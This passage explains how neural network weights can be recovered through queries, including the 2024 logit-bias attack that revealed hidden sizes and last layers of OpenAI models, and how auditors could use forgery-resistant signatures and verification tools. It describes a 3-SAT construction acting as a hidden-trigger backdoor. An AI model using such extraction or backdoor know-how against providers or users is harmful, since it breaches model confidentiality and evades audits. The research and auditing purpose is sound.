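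Image classifiers come closer to what the methods require, but most pictures use only 256 levels of brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004. The 2020 program changes its inputs by around 0.00001, about 400 times less. It can also send values far outside the range a picture file can contain. The published extractions of digit and photograph classifiers avoided both limits because the researchers ran the networks themselves and could input any numbers. A model that takes measurements, such as the loan model or the predictor of stroke outcomes, might be a more realistic target if its provider accepts numbers with many decimal places.

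### 16-bit arithmetic

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, rounding each to the nearest number the format can hold. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0009765625, and the next after 8 is 8.0078125 (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026). In the 64-bit format, the gap after 1 is about 0.0000000000000002.

Rounding to 16-bit numbers hides small changes in the output. In the earlier one-neuron network, the output at (0.1, 1) is 0.6 and the slope along x₁ is 6, so a step of 0.00001 along x₁ should raise the output by 0.00006. But 16-bit numbers near 0.6 are about 0.0005 apart, so the two outputs will usually round to the same number and the slope will appear to be zero. A bigger step produces a bigger change, but in a network with thousands of neurons it is likely to cross several creases at once. The network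 also rounds inside every layer, which turns each flat piece of its surface into a fine, irregular staircase.

Rounding can even erase a weight. In the 16-bit format, 8 + 0.003 and 8 + 0.002 both round to 8. If a weight's contribution to a large total is always this small, its exact value doesn't affect the output, and no query can reveal it. Qaiss and colleagues ran into this problem with a different method, which recovers weights by measuring a chip's power consumption while it runs the model. Their simulated attacker could not copy a 21-layer image classifier even with 200,000 noise-free measurements. They add that the query-based methods don't apply to their networks, which are larger, don't narrow from layer to layer and calculate in 16 bits.

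The precision of the calculations matters more here than the precision of the stored weights. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report for an MIT course, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded the weights of very small networks to 16 bits but kept the calculations in 64 bits. The 2020 program still worked almost perfectly, because the network with rounded weights remained a ReLU network with sharp creases.

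Recovering larger networks is likely to require more numerical precision, because errors build up from layer to layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the number of bits needed to grow polynomially with the size of the network. That growth is manageable if the precision can be chosen, but an auditor has to accept the precision that the provider uses, and providers have moved to fewer bits as their models have grown. In their talk, Carlini and colleagues said they could recover weights to at most 40 bits of precision. A number in the 16-bit format has only 11 significant bits.

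### Answers that vary

The methods subtract nearly equal outputs, so they also need the same input to produce the same output down to the last digit. Low precision makes this harder to guarantee, because the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the 16-bit format, (8 + 0.003) + 0.003 is 8 because each 0.003 is rounded away, but 8 + (0.003 + 0.003) is 8.0078125 because 0.006 is large enough to round up. A graphics processor divides long sums among many units, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests it handles at once.

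Chat services add a larger source of variation by choosing their words partly at random. A provider may also replace the model during the extraction, so the answers from before and after the change come from different weights.

### Size

These methods don't work on a model with 100 billion weights at any speed. Even if they did, the queries could take decades or longer. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per weight on their largest network. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would take 3 trillion queries, or about 95 years at a thousand queries a second. The eight-layer digit network in the EUROCRYPT 2026 paper took about 44,000 queries per weight, which would mean about 140,000 years for the same model at the same speed.

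The minimum number of queries that any method would need can also be roughly calculated. A hundred billion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 trillion bits. If each query returned one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would supply at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. Recovering every bit would therefore take at least 96 billion queries, or about three years at a thousand a second, unless the weights followed some pattern that allowed a shorter description. If each answer contained all 100,000 raw scores in 16-bit precision, the minimum would fall to a million queries. The amount of information would then no longer be the obstacle, but a researcher would still have to find a way to calculate the weights from it.

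### Networks that no method can extract

Better methods might remove some of these obstacles, but no method can extract every network efficiently. In their talk, Carlini and colleagues excluded "pathologically worst-case" networks and gave a reduction from 3-SAT as an example. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

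A small ReLU network can contain such a list. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. With one neuron of this kind for each condition, a final neuron can compute

ReLU(1 − number of failed conditions),

which is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A few more neurons can subtract a penalty for values between 0 and 1, so that fractional inputs don't give the answer away. If only one assignment satisfies the list, the output is zero except close to that assignment. With 40 variables there are 2⁴⁰ possible assignments, about a trillion, and each query tests at most one of them. A researcher who has seen only zeros can't tell this network from one that always outputs zero.

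This argument and the bound that Jagielski and colleagues proved for their narrow networks both concern the number of queries, and neither needs an unproved assumption. But the networks in both cases output zero on almost all inputs, so a copy that always outputs zero would be right on nearly all of them. Neither result therefore shows that an approximate copy is hard to make.

Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) closed that loophole in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They proved that no efficient method can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth, even approximately, from queries of its own choice. The answers to these queries, which they call label queries, are the network's real-valued outputs, not just the winning class. Their proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist and that networks of constant depth can compute them. A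 pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from random ones. If a network's weights contain the key, a researcher who could build even a moderately good copy could predict outputs for new inputs, and so distinguish them from random ones.

These results still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted it with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. A faster 3-SAT algorithm helps someone who can read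 the list of conditions, but a researcher limited to queries sees only the network's answers and still faces the trillion possible assignments. Pseudorandom functions have to resist polynomial-time attacks. The refutation undermines claims that breaking some of them takes fully exponential time, but 3-SAT may still take more than polynomial time, because P versus NP remains open.

The construction above is in effect a backdoor with a 40-bit trigger. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, and Carlini and colleagues claimed success only for networks trained in the usual way. But a provider with something to hide could add one on purpose.

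### Rounding and protective training

Tokens, attention and 16-bit arithmetic make weights harder to recover, although nobody introduced them for that purpose. Defences that researchers have proposed specifically to protect weights have been less effective, at least on small networks.

One proposed defense is to round the outputs before returning them. Noman and colleagues found that rounding to 32 bits stopped the 2020 program in all nine attempts and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. However, an adapted method succeeded at 32 bits on every network they tested with one hidden layer. Rounding to 16 bits stopped the adapted method in five out of six attempts and changed the outputs by about five parts in a million, but a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers produced a usable copy even at eight bits. Rounding and added noise also greatly reduced Hasan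 and Vassilev's recovery of transformer blocks at first, but after they adapted their method, the average alignment was back above 0.9.

The other proposal changes how the network is trained. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) presented what they called the first defence against cryptanalytic parameter extraction, and reported that existing methods failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. The methods this defence is meant to stop don't work on large language models such as ChatGPT, although Aysu listed those models in the university's announcement among the many commercial AI systems that are neural networks (NC State, 2025).

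Wu, Liu and colleagues defeated the protection about a year later, in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026). They tested six protected digit classifiers. The original method recovered none of the signatures in the protected first layer, while their method recovered all of them, with a relative error of at most one in five million. They could see raw outputs, choose any input and make unlimited queries, so their result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a deployed service.

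## What has been recovered from commercial language models?

Nobody has computed all the weights of a large language model from its answers, because text inputs, attention layers and low precision defeat the methods described so far. But in March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed how to recover part of a commercial model. Both started with the model's last layer, rather than working from the input towards the output as the methods for ReLU networks do, so they never had to deal with the earlier layers.

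### Why the last layer leaks

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, its earlier layers condense the text so far into a hidden vector, which is a list of h numbers. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has l tokens, the last layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns, and the scores are

z = W g,

where g is the hidden vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

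A language model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than its hidden vector has numbers. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Researchers call this mismatch the softmax bottleneck. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that it prevents the model from producing every possible set of probabilities.

A model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, (u, v), shows how this gives the hidden size away. Suppose its last layer computes u for "cat", v for "dog", u + v for "fox" and 2u − v for "owl". Three texts might produce these scores:

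| Text | Hidden vector | cat | dog | fox | owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

A customer who sees only the scores can notice that the third list is the sum of the first two. Any other list from this model will also be a sum of multiples of the first two. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after we remove, one at a time, each row that is a sum of multiples of the rest. Here the rank is two, the length of the hidden vector, even though each list contains four numbers. All the lists lie in a plane within a four-dimensional space. Finlayson and colleagues call this smaller space the model's image.

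Services that return scores usually give log-probabilities instead of raw scores. For the first text, these are −2.42, −4.42, −1.42 and −0.42. Each is the raw score minus 5.42, so the differences between tokens stay the same, and those differences are enough to find the hidden size.

Real models round their outputs, so no list is exactly a combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The first h values are large, and the rest are tiny and result from rounding. When they collected outputs from Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose with every new list until it reached 2,048, then stayed there. Their estimates of the hidden size were correct to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they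 got 757 instead of 768, and traced the difference to the model itself, which in effect uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The lists also reveal the last layer's weights, but not uniquely. In the example, the model could use s = u + v in place of u. The last layer would then compute s − v, v, s and 2s − 3v, and every score would stay the same. In general, an outsider can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that for a standard transformer, no number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely.

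### Five OpenAI models

At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature known as logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used the two features together to reconstruct complete lists of scores. They had OpenAI's permission, and one of them worked there. They found the hidden sizes of five models:

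| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find the size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

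OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published the first three because OpenAI had already marked those models for retirement, and withheld the other two at the company's request. They recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, to keep the other weights secure, and afterwards deleted the data.

After the researchers aligned the recovered weights of ada and babbage with the originals, the typical error was at most 0.0007. Recovering the smaller models' weights cost very little money but took many queries. At ten queries a second, 40 million would take 46 days.

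Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested defences such as removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combined it with log-probabilities. OpenAI has also changed the log-probabilities it returns so that they no longer reflect the logit bias a customer sets.

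A provider can also disguise the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, too weak to affect the model's predictions noticeably. Judging by its outputs, the model then appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768. An auditor who measures the hidden size of a commercial model therefore has to trust that the provider hasn't padded it.

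### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Working without OpenAI, Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, which Carlini and colleagues had withheld. In February 2024, Finlayson's team collected nearly 6,000 full lists of token probabilities from a later version of the model for under $1,000. The singular values of these lists dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The same procedure had recovered the exact hidden sizes of open Pythia models, which ranged from 512 to 1,024.

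The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on the hidden size, but the published estimate is 4,096. Designers usually choose powers of two, and faulty data can only make the hidden size look bigger, because each corrupted list adds a direction that the model can't produce. About 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference. There was some reason to expect them, since the service gave several slightly different answers to the same query, possibly because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the 4,096 figure.

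Finlayson and colleagues used the hidden size to guess the size of the whole model. Most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. The total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Leakage as a check on providers

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw, but Finlayson and colleagues described it as a possible "feature" that providers could keep on purpose. Customers who pay for a named model usually can't tell whether the provider has changed it, but they could detect a change by checking the model's image.

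Take the four-token model again. Its score for "fox" always equals the sum of its scores for "cat" and "dog". Suppose that a text which used to give the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5 now gives 2, 2, 4 and 2. The rule still holds, and so does the one for "owl", so the last layer is probably unchanged. Something earlier must be different, perhaps a hidden instruction that the provider adds to every prompt. If the text now gave 3, 1, 5 and 5, the rule for "fox" would fail, and the last layer itself must have changed. Finlayson and colleagues set out the possibilities:

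| Scores for the same text | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or further training of some earlier layers |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank amount | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank correction to the weights |
| Changed | Changed | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

They left detecting the LoRA case for later work, but they did show that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M fitted only that checkpoint's image, not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it. So once the images of several models are known, a single full list of scores can identify which of them produced it, even without the prompt.

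They also proposed using the image to catch companies that sell access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, because two models are very unlikely to share an image by chance. But a company could change the model's image by fine-tuning it slightly, so the lack of a match would prove little.

They argued that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. Knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor build a better model, and complete lists of scores only make existing kinds of copying cheaper. They also argued that the available defences were unattractive. Removing logit bias would work, but customers use it to block unwanted words. An architecture without the bottleneck would also work, but the provider would have to train a new model.

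Providers can block this method, which limits its use for holding them to account. It requires far more detailed answers than most customers need, and a company that wants to hide its updates can stop providing them. The method also shows that a model has changed but not how its behaviour has changed. For example, a new hidden prompt would change the scores but not the image, whether it corrected a spelling habit or made the model praise the provider's products. An auditor could use the signal to decide when to repeat an audit, but statistical tests that compare a model's answers over time can do a similar job with less access.

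### The ellipse

Another drawback of using the image to prove where an output came from is that anyone who knows the image can forge an output. In the example, a forger who has collected the first two lists can add multiples of them together to make any number of new lists that fit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, studied a stricter pattern that Carlini and colleagues had described in an appendix.

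Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, so that it always has the same length. In a simplified version, the model divides each vector x by its length,

x̂ = x / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_h²).

Possible hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, or on a circle if h is two. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid (the equivalent of an ellipse in more dimensions), and all the model's lists of scores lie on its surface.

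In the four-token model, rescaling would mean that u² + v² = 1. Since u is the score for "cat" and v is the score for "fox" minus the score for "cat", every list would satisfy

cat² + (fox − cat)² = 1,

which is the equation of an ellipse. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.4, and 0.6² + 0.8² is indeed 1. A forger who knew only the image might present 1, 1, 2 and 1. This list obeys the rules for "fox" and "owl", but the left side of the equation comes to 2, so it can't have come from the model.

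Finlayson and colleagues tested this on open models from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss families. To make the test harder, they first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the images of the others, as a forger would. The outputs were still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced them. The ellipse even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before training ended.

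#### The cost of recovering it

Finding the image takes about h full lists of scores, but finding the ellipse takes about h²/2, because its equation contains a term for every pair of dimensions. Many services reveal only a few scores per query, so the number of queries grows roughly as h³ log h. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting the data at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

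| Model | Hidden size | Full lists needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The last figure is hypothetical. Llama 3 70B is an open model, and the figure is based on the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo.

Calculating the ellipse from this data is harder still. The known methods take time proportional to h⁶, where h is the hidden size, so doubling h multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues calculated the ellipse with high accuracy for a model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They roughly estimate, by extrapolation, that a model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors. No one has proved that the problem requires this much time, so a faster algorithm could shorten it.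 Finlayson and colleagues also have not ruled out forging outputs without first finding the ellipse.

#### Settling a dispute about an output

The ellipse is useful as a shared secret because finding it is much harder than checking an output against it. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires providers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse without needing the prompt or the rest of the weights.

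The check authenticates the scores for one token at a time, so someone could save real lists of scores from many conversations and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. To prevent this, the third party could keep a record of everything the model has ever produced, which would be expensive. It could also test whether each list fits the words before it, since log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the preceding text. The third party would also have to be trustworthy, because anyone who holds the ellipse can produce lists that pass.

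In this proposal, the auditor gets the secret from the provider instead of extracting it, and relies on extraction being impractical for everyone else. The user gets evidence only if the service returned log-probabilities.

### Signatures from rankings

A service could withhold the tokens' scores and still reveal their order, from most to least likely. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, showed that this order can also identify a model. In one example, a model can produce only eight of the 24 possible orders of four tokens (leaving out ties). As the vocabulary grows, the share of orders a model can produce shrinks so fast that a full ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other to produce.

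One test used 100 rankings from a late training stage of Pythia 70M. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of these rankings in full. The signature therefore reveals even tiny updates, but it can't show that two slightly different versions are related.

Forging this signature would mean building a last layer that allows the same set of rankings. Finlayson and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof concerns the worst case, and the researchers note that the difficulty of a typical case remains unknown. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a hidden size of 64, they tried to fit new matrices to 48 of the original's rankings. Three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices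 could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

A full ranking of tokens also reveals the last layer approximately, even when the probabilities are hidden. The approximation was much too rough to forge the signature. For Pythia 70M, a service could show between about 370 and 16,000 of the top tokens, enough to identify the model without revealing a useful copy of the layer. Larger models need longer lists. Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version.

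### What services return in late 2026

No leading service returns log-probabilities for anything close to 2,481 tokens. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, still lists them for up to 20 tokens at each position, but support differs between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users reported that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some log-probabilities when reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before answering, was off. They also quoted an error message that included the words "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* said this has been true of OpenAI's reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview.

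Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same restriction on log-probabilities applies to these models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return only text.

Google has gone further and stopped returning log-probabilities for its newest Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users complained that log-probabilities had stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that the service was working as intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's service rejects requests for log-probabilities.

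Some companies that run other developers' models return more log probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, offers up to 20 per token (*Log Probabilities*). But many models on such services are open, so an auditor can download their weights instead of recovering them through queries.

The commercial models whose last layers were recovered in 2024 are no longer available. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to shut down on September 28, 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo on October 23, and neither is still on its list of upcoming retirements. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models without reasoning, will shut down on January 14, 2027.

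Protecting weights is probably only one reason for this trend, because log-probabilities can also help outsiders reconstruct a hidden prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the scores of the top 20 tokens contain information about the input that a user would expect to stay hidden. With as few as 100 examples, the researchers could predict details that the question had not asked about better than chance. A provider can therefore defend removing log-probabilities on privacy grounds, which weakens the case for keeping them for auditors.

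### How much of a model the last layer is

In a large model, the last layer contains only a small share of the weights. Its size is the hidden size multiplied by the vocabulary:

| Model | Hidden size | Vocabulary | Weights in the last layer | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 50,304 | 26 million | 37% |
| Olmo 3 8B | 4,096 | 100,352 | 411 million | 5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 262 million | 0.4% |
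| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

The last layer's share of a model's weights tends to fall as models grow, because doubling the hidden size doubles the last layer but roughly quadruples each earlier layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go on to recover the layer before it, since the earlier layers are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered, and valued the result mainly as proof that someone could extract any weights at all from a commercial model.

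An auditor would learn a few things about behaviour from the image. In the four-token model, the score for "cat" is always the average of the scores for "dog" and "owl", so no prompt can make "cat" the single most likely token. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the image is enough to find such tokens in a real model.

But most of what an auditor wants to know depends on the earlier layers. The last layer of the example shows that the hidden vector (3, 1) makes "owl" the most likely token, but not which texts produce that vector. If a model gives worse advice to women than to men, or behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger, the earlier layers may be the cause. A provider could make a safe model dangerous by retraining only those layers, and even an auditor who recovered the last layer exactly would get the same weights for both versions.

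## What would an auditor learn from recovered weights?

An auditor who had every layer of a model could learn far more than from the last layer alone. Only small networks are currently candidates for full recovery, such as one that scores loan applications or flags suspicious card payments. If a lender's network met all the conditions for extraction and an auditor recovered its weights, the auditor could run the copy as often as they liked, without paying for queries or showing the lender what they were testing. They could also prove statements about every input in a range, which queries alone don't allow.

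### Proving a limit on the score

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system always meets a condition. For a neural network, the auditor specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, for example that the risk score of an applicant without debts never exceeds 0.70. A verification tool then looks for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the condition. If the tool runs out of time, the auditor still doesn't know whether the network always meets the condition.

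The two-neuron network from earlier shows how such a proof works. It computes

3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the auditor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 17. The first neuron's total is at most 3 and the second's is at most 2, so the output is at most 3·3 + 5·2 = 19. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the two neurons can't reach their maximums on the same input. The first reaches its maximum when x₂ is 0 and the second when x₂ is 1.

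The auditor can tighten the limit by dividing the range of x₂ into four equal parts and repeating the calculation for each:

| Range of x₂ | First total at most | Second total at most | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 3 | 1.25 | 15.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 15.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 16.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2.25 | 2 | 16.75 |

All four limits are below 17, which completes the proof. Dividing a problem until every part is easy enough is called branch and bound. Better tools also track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Here neither total is ever negative, so both ReLUs pass their totals on unchanged and the output is 11x₁ + 2x₂ + 3. Its maximum is 16, so there is no need to divide the problem. Random testing would also find values close to 16, but could not rule out a higher one.

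### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the condition in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines branch and bound with limits that depend on the inputs. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

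The table gives the best result by any one tool on six sets of problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
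| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |

A credit model with a few dozen inputs would probably be most like the first two rows. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons in six layers, and some problems involving them originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The image problems are harder, even though they usually cover only tiny changes to a single picture.

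Verification therefore works on much larger networks than extraction does. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, although some of the problems set for it involved changing a single pixel. The largest full extraction described earlier recovered about 100,000 weights, nearly all in one layer, and none recovered a network shaped like the collision-avoidance ones. The competition's networks have not grown lately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks in the same range for the year before.

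Verification tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer, the tool in fourth place gave 94, and an unfinished tool gave 955, mostly because of a late programming error. An auditor can check a counterexample by sending it to the lender's system as a query, but can't check a proof this way. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, an auditor would be wise to run two or more tools on the same question.

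### Finding failures with and without gradients

Weights also make it easier to search for failures. With them, an auditor can calculate the whole gradient at once and see which changes to an application would raise the score fastest. Without them, the auditor has to estimate the gradient using one query for each input variable and one more for the starting point, then repeat this after every step of the search.

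The competition happened to include a fairly direct comparison between SobolBox, which uses only a network's inputs and outputs, and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that follows gradients and then tries a simple proof. SobolBox spreads test points evenly over the permitted range and searches further around the most extreme results. Both tools ran on the same type of computer, without a graphics processor.

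The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, which is small enough to extract easily. They belong to a system that recognises, among other things, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into the 30 numbers that the network takes as input. The network had to classify every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence in the same way. SuperSimple found all 662 known violations of this requirement, and SobolBox found 203. Each problem had a 20-second limit, so SobolBox might have found more with extra time.

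On the collision-avoidance networks, however, which have five inputs, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations and SuperSimple found only 38. An auditor may therefore lose little by searching without weights when a model has very few inputs. But SobolBox cannot prove that a condition holds. When it reports that a condition holds, this only means that a thorough search found no violation.

The auditor also has to interpret the violations. Many points in a safeNLP box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, just as a range of loan applications may include a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The auditor has to choose ranges that exclude impossible cases, or check afterwards which violations could really occur.

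### Applicants who differ in one attribute

An auditor can test for discrimination by sending the same loan application twice, once as a man and once as a woman. Two queries settle the matter for one applicant. The stricter condition, which researchers call individual fairness, requires the same decision for every possible pair:

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are values of the protected attribute and x stands for everything else.

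If every first-layer weight attached to the protected attribute is zero, the auditor can tell directly from the weights that the attribute can't affect any decision. Otherwise the auditor needs a tool that compares two copies of the network. An ordinary robustness test, which checks that small changes to an input don't change the decision, can't replace this tool. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that extending such a test to all applicants would require the network to make the same decision about everyone.

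The tool FairQuant calculates the range of a network's possible outputs separately for the women and the men in a group. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, it has proved that changing gender would not change the decision for anyone in that group. If not, it divides the group and tries again. In one example, a small hiring network has three inputs: an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and experience from 0 to 5 years. There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The first attempt, on all 30, is inconclusive. After dividing them by interview score, FairQuant proves equal treatment for the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and then for the six with a score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include a violation, in which the network accepts the woman and rejects the man when both have a score of 1 and three years' experience.

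Sixty queries would have been enough for this example, but a real application form allows far more combinations. Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on networks trained on four standard datasets, covering credit risk, bank marketing, income and repeat offending. It often finished in seconds on problems where Fairify, the only earlier tool of its kind, ran for 30 minutes and proved little or nothing. FairQuant can also guarantee a minimum, for example that at least 80% of possible applicants would get the same decision either way.

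More tools can now handle such comparisons. PyFair, presented in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), searches for violations with a "dual network" that processes both members of a pair. In 2026 the verification competition adopted a new format for conditions that involve the same network more than once, such as the condition that a higher income never makes a loan less likely.

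An auditor should expect to find violations. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Biswas and Rajan, who developed Fairify, examined 25 classifiers and proved that 19 were unfair, while the other six remained undecided. Since a single pair is enough to fail a classifier, these results don't show how many people any of them would treat unfairly. FairQuant's percentages are more useful for that.

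Passing the test would not rule out discrimination either. Even if race isn't an input, a model may disadvantage one racial group by using inputs that differ between groups, such as postcode or income. To measure that effect, the auditor needs data on who applies, which the weights don't contain.

### Inspecting the neurons

An auditor can read the weights into each neuron to see which combinations of inputs the model uses. For example, one neuron in a credit model might respond mainly to a handful of postcodes. The auditor could then check whether one ethnic group predominates in those areas, and whether changing only the postcode changes decisions. Inspecting the weights could also suggest where to look for undesirable biases in a system's reasoning, which Casper and colleagues warn can exist even when the system passes simple statistical tests for discrimination.

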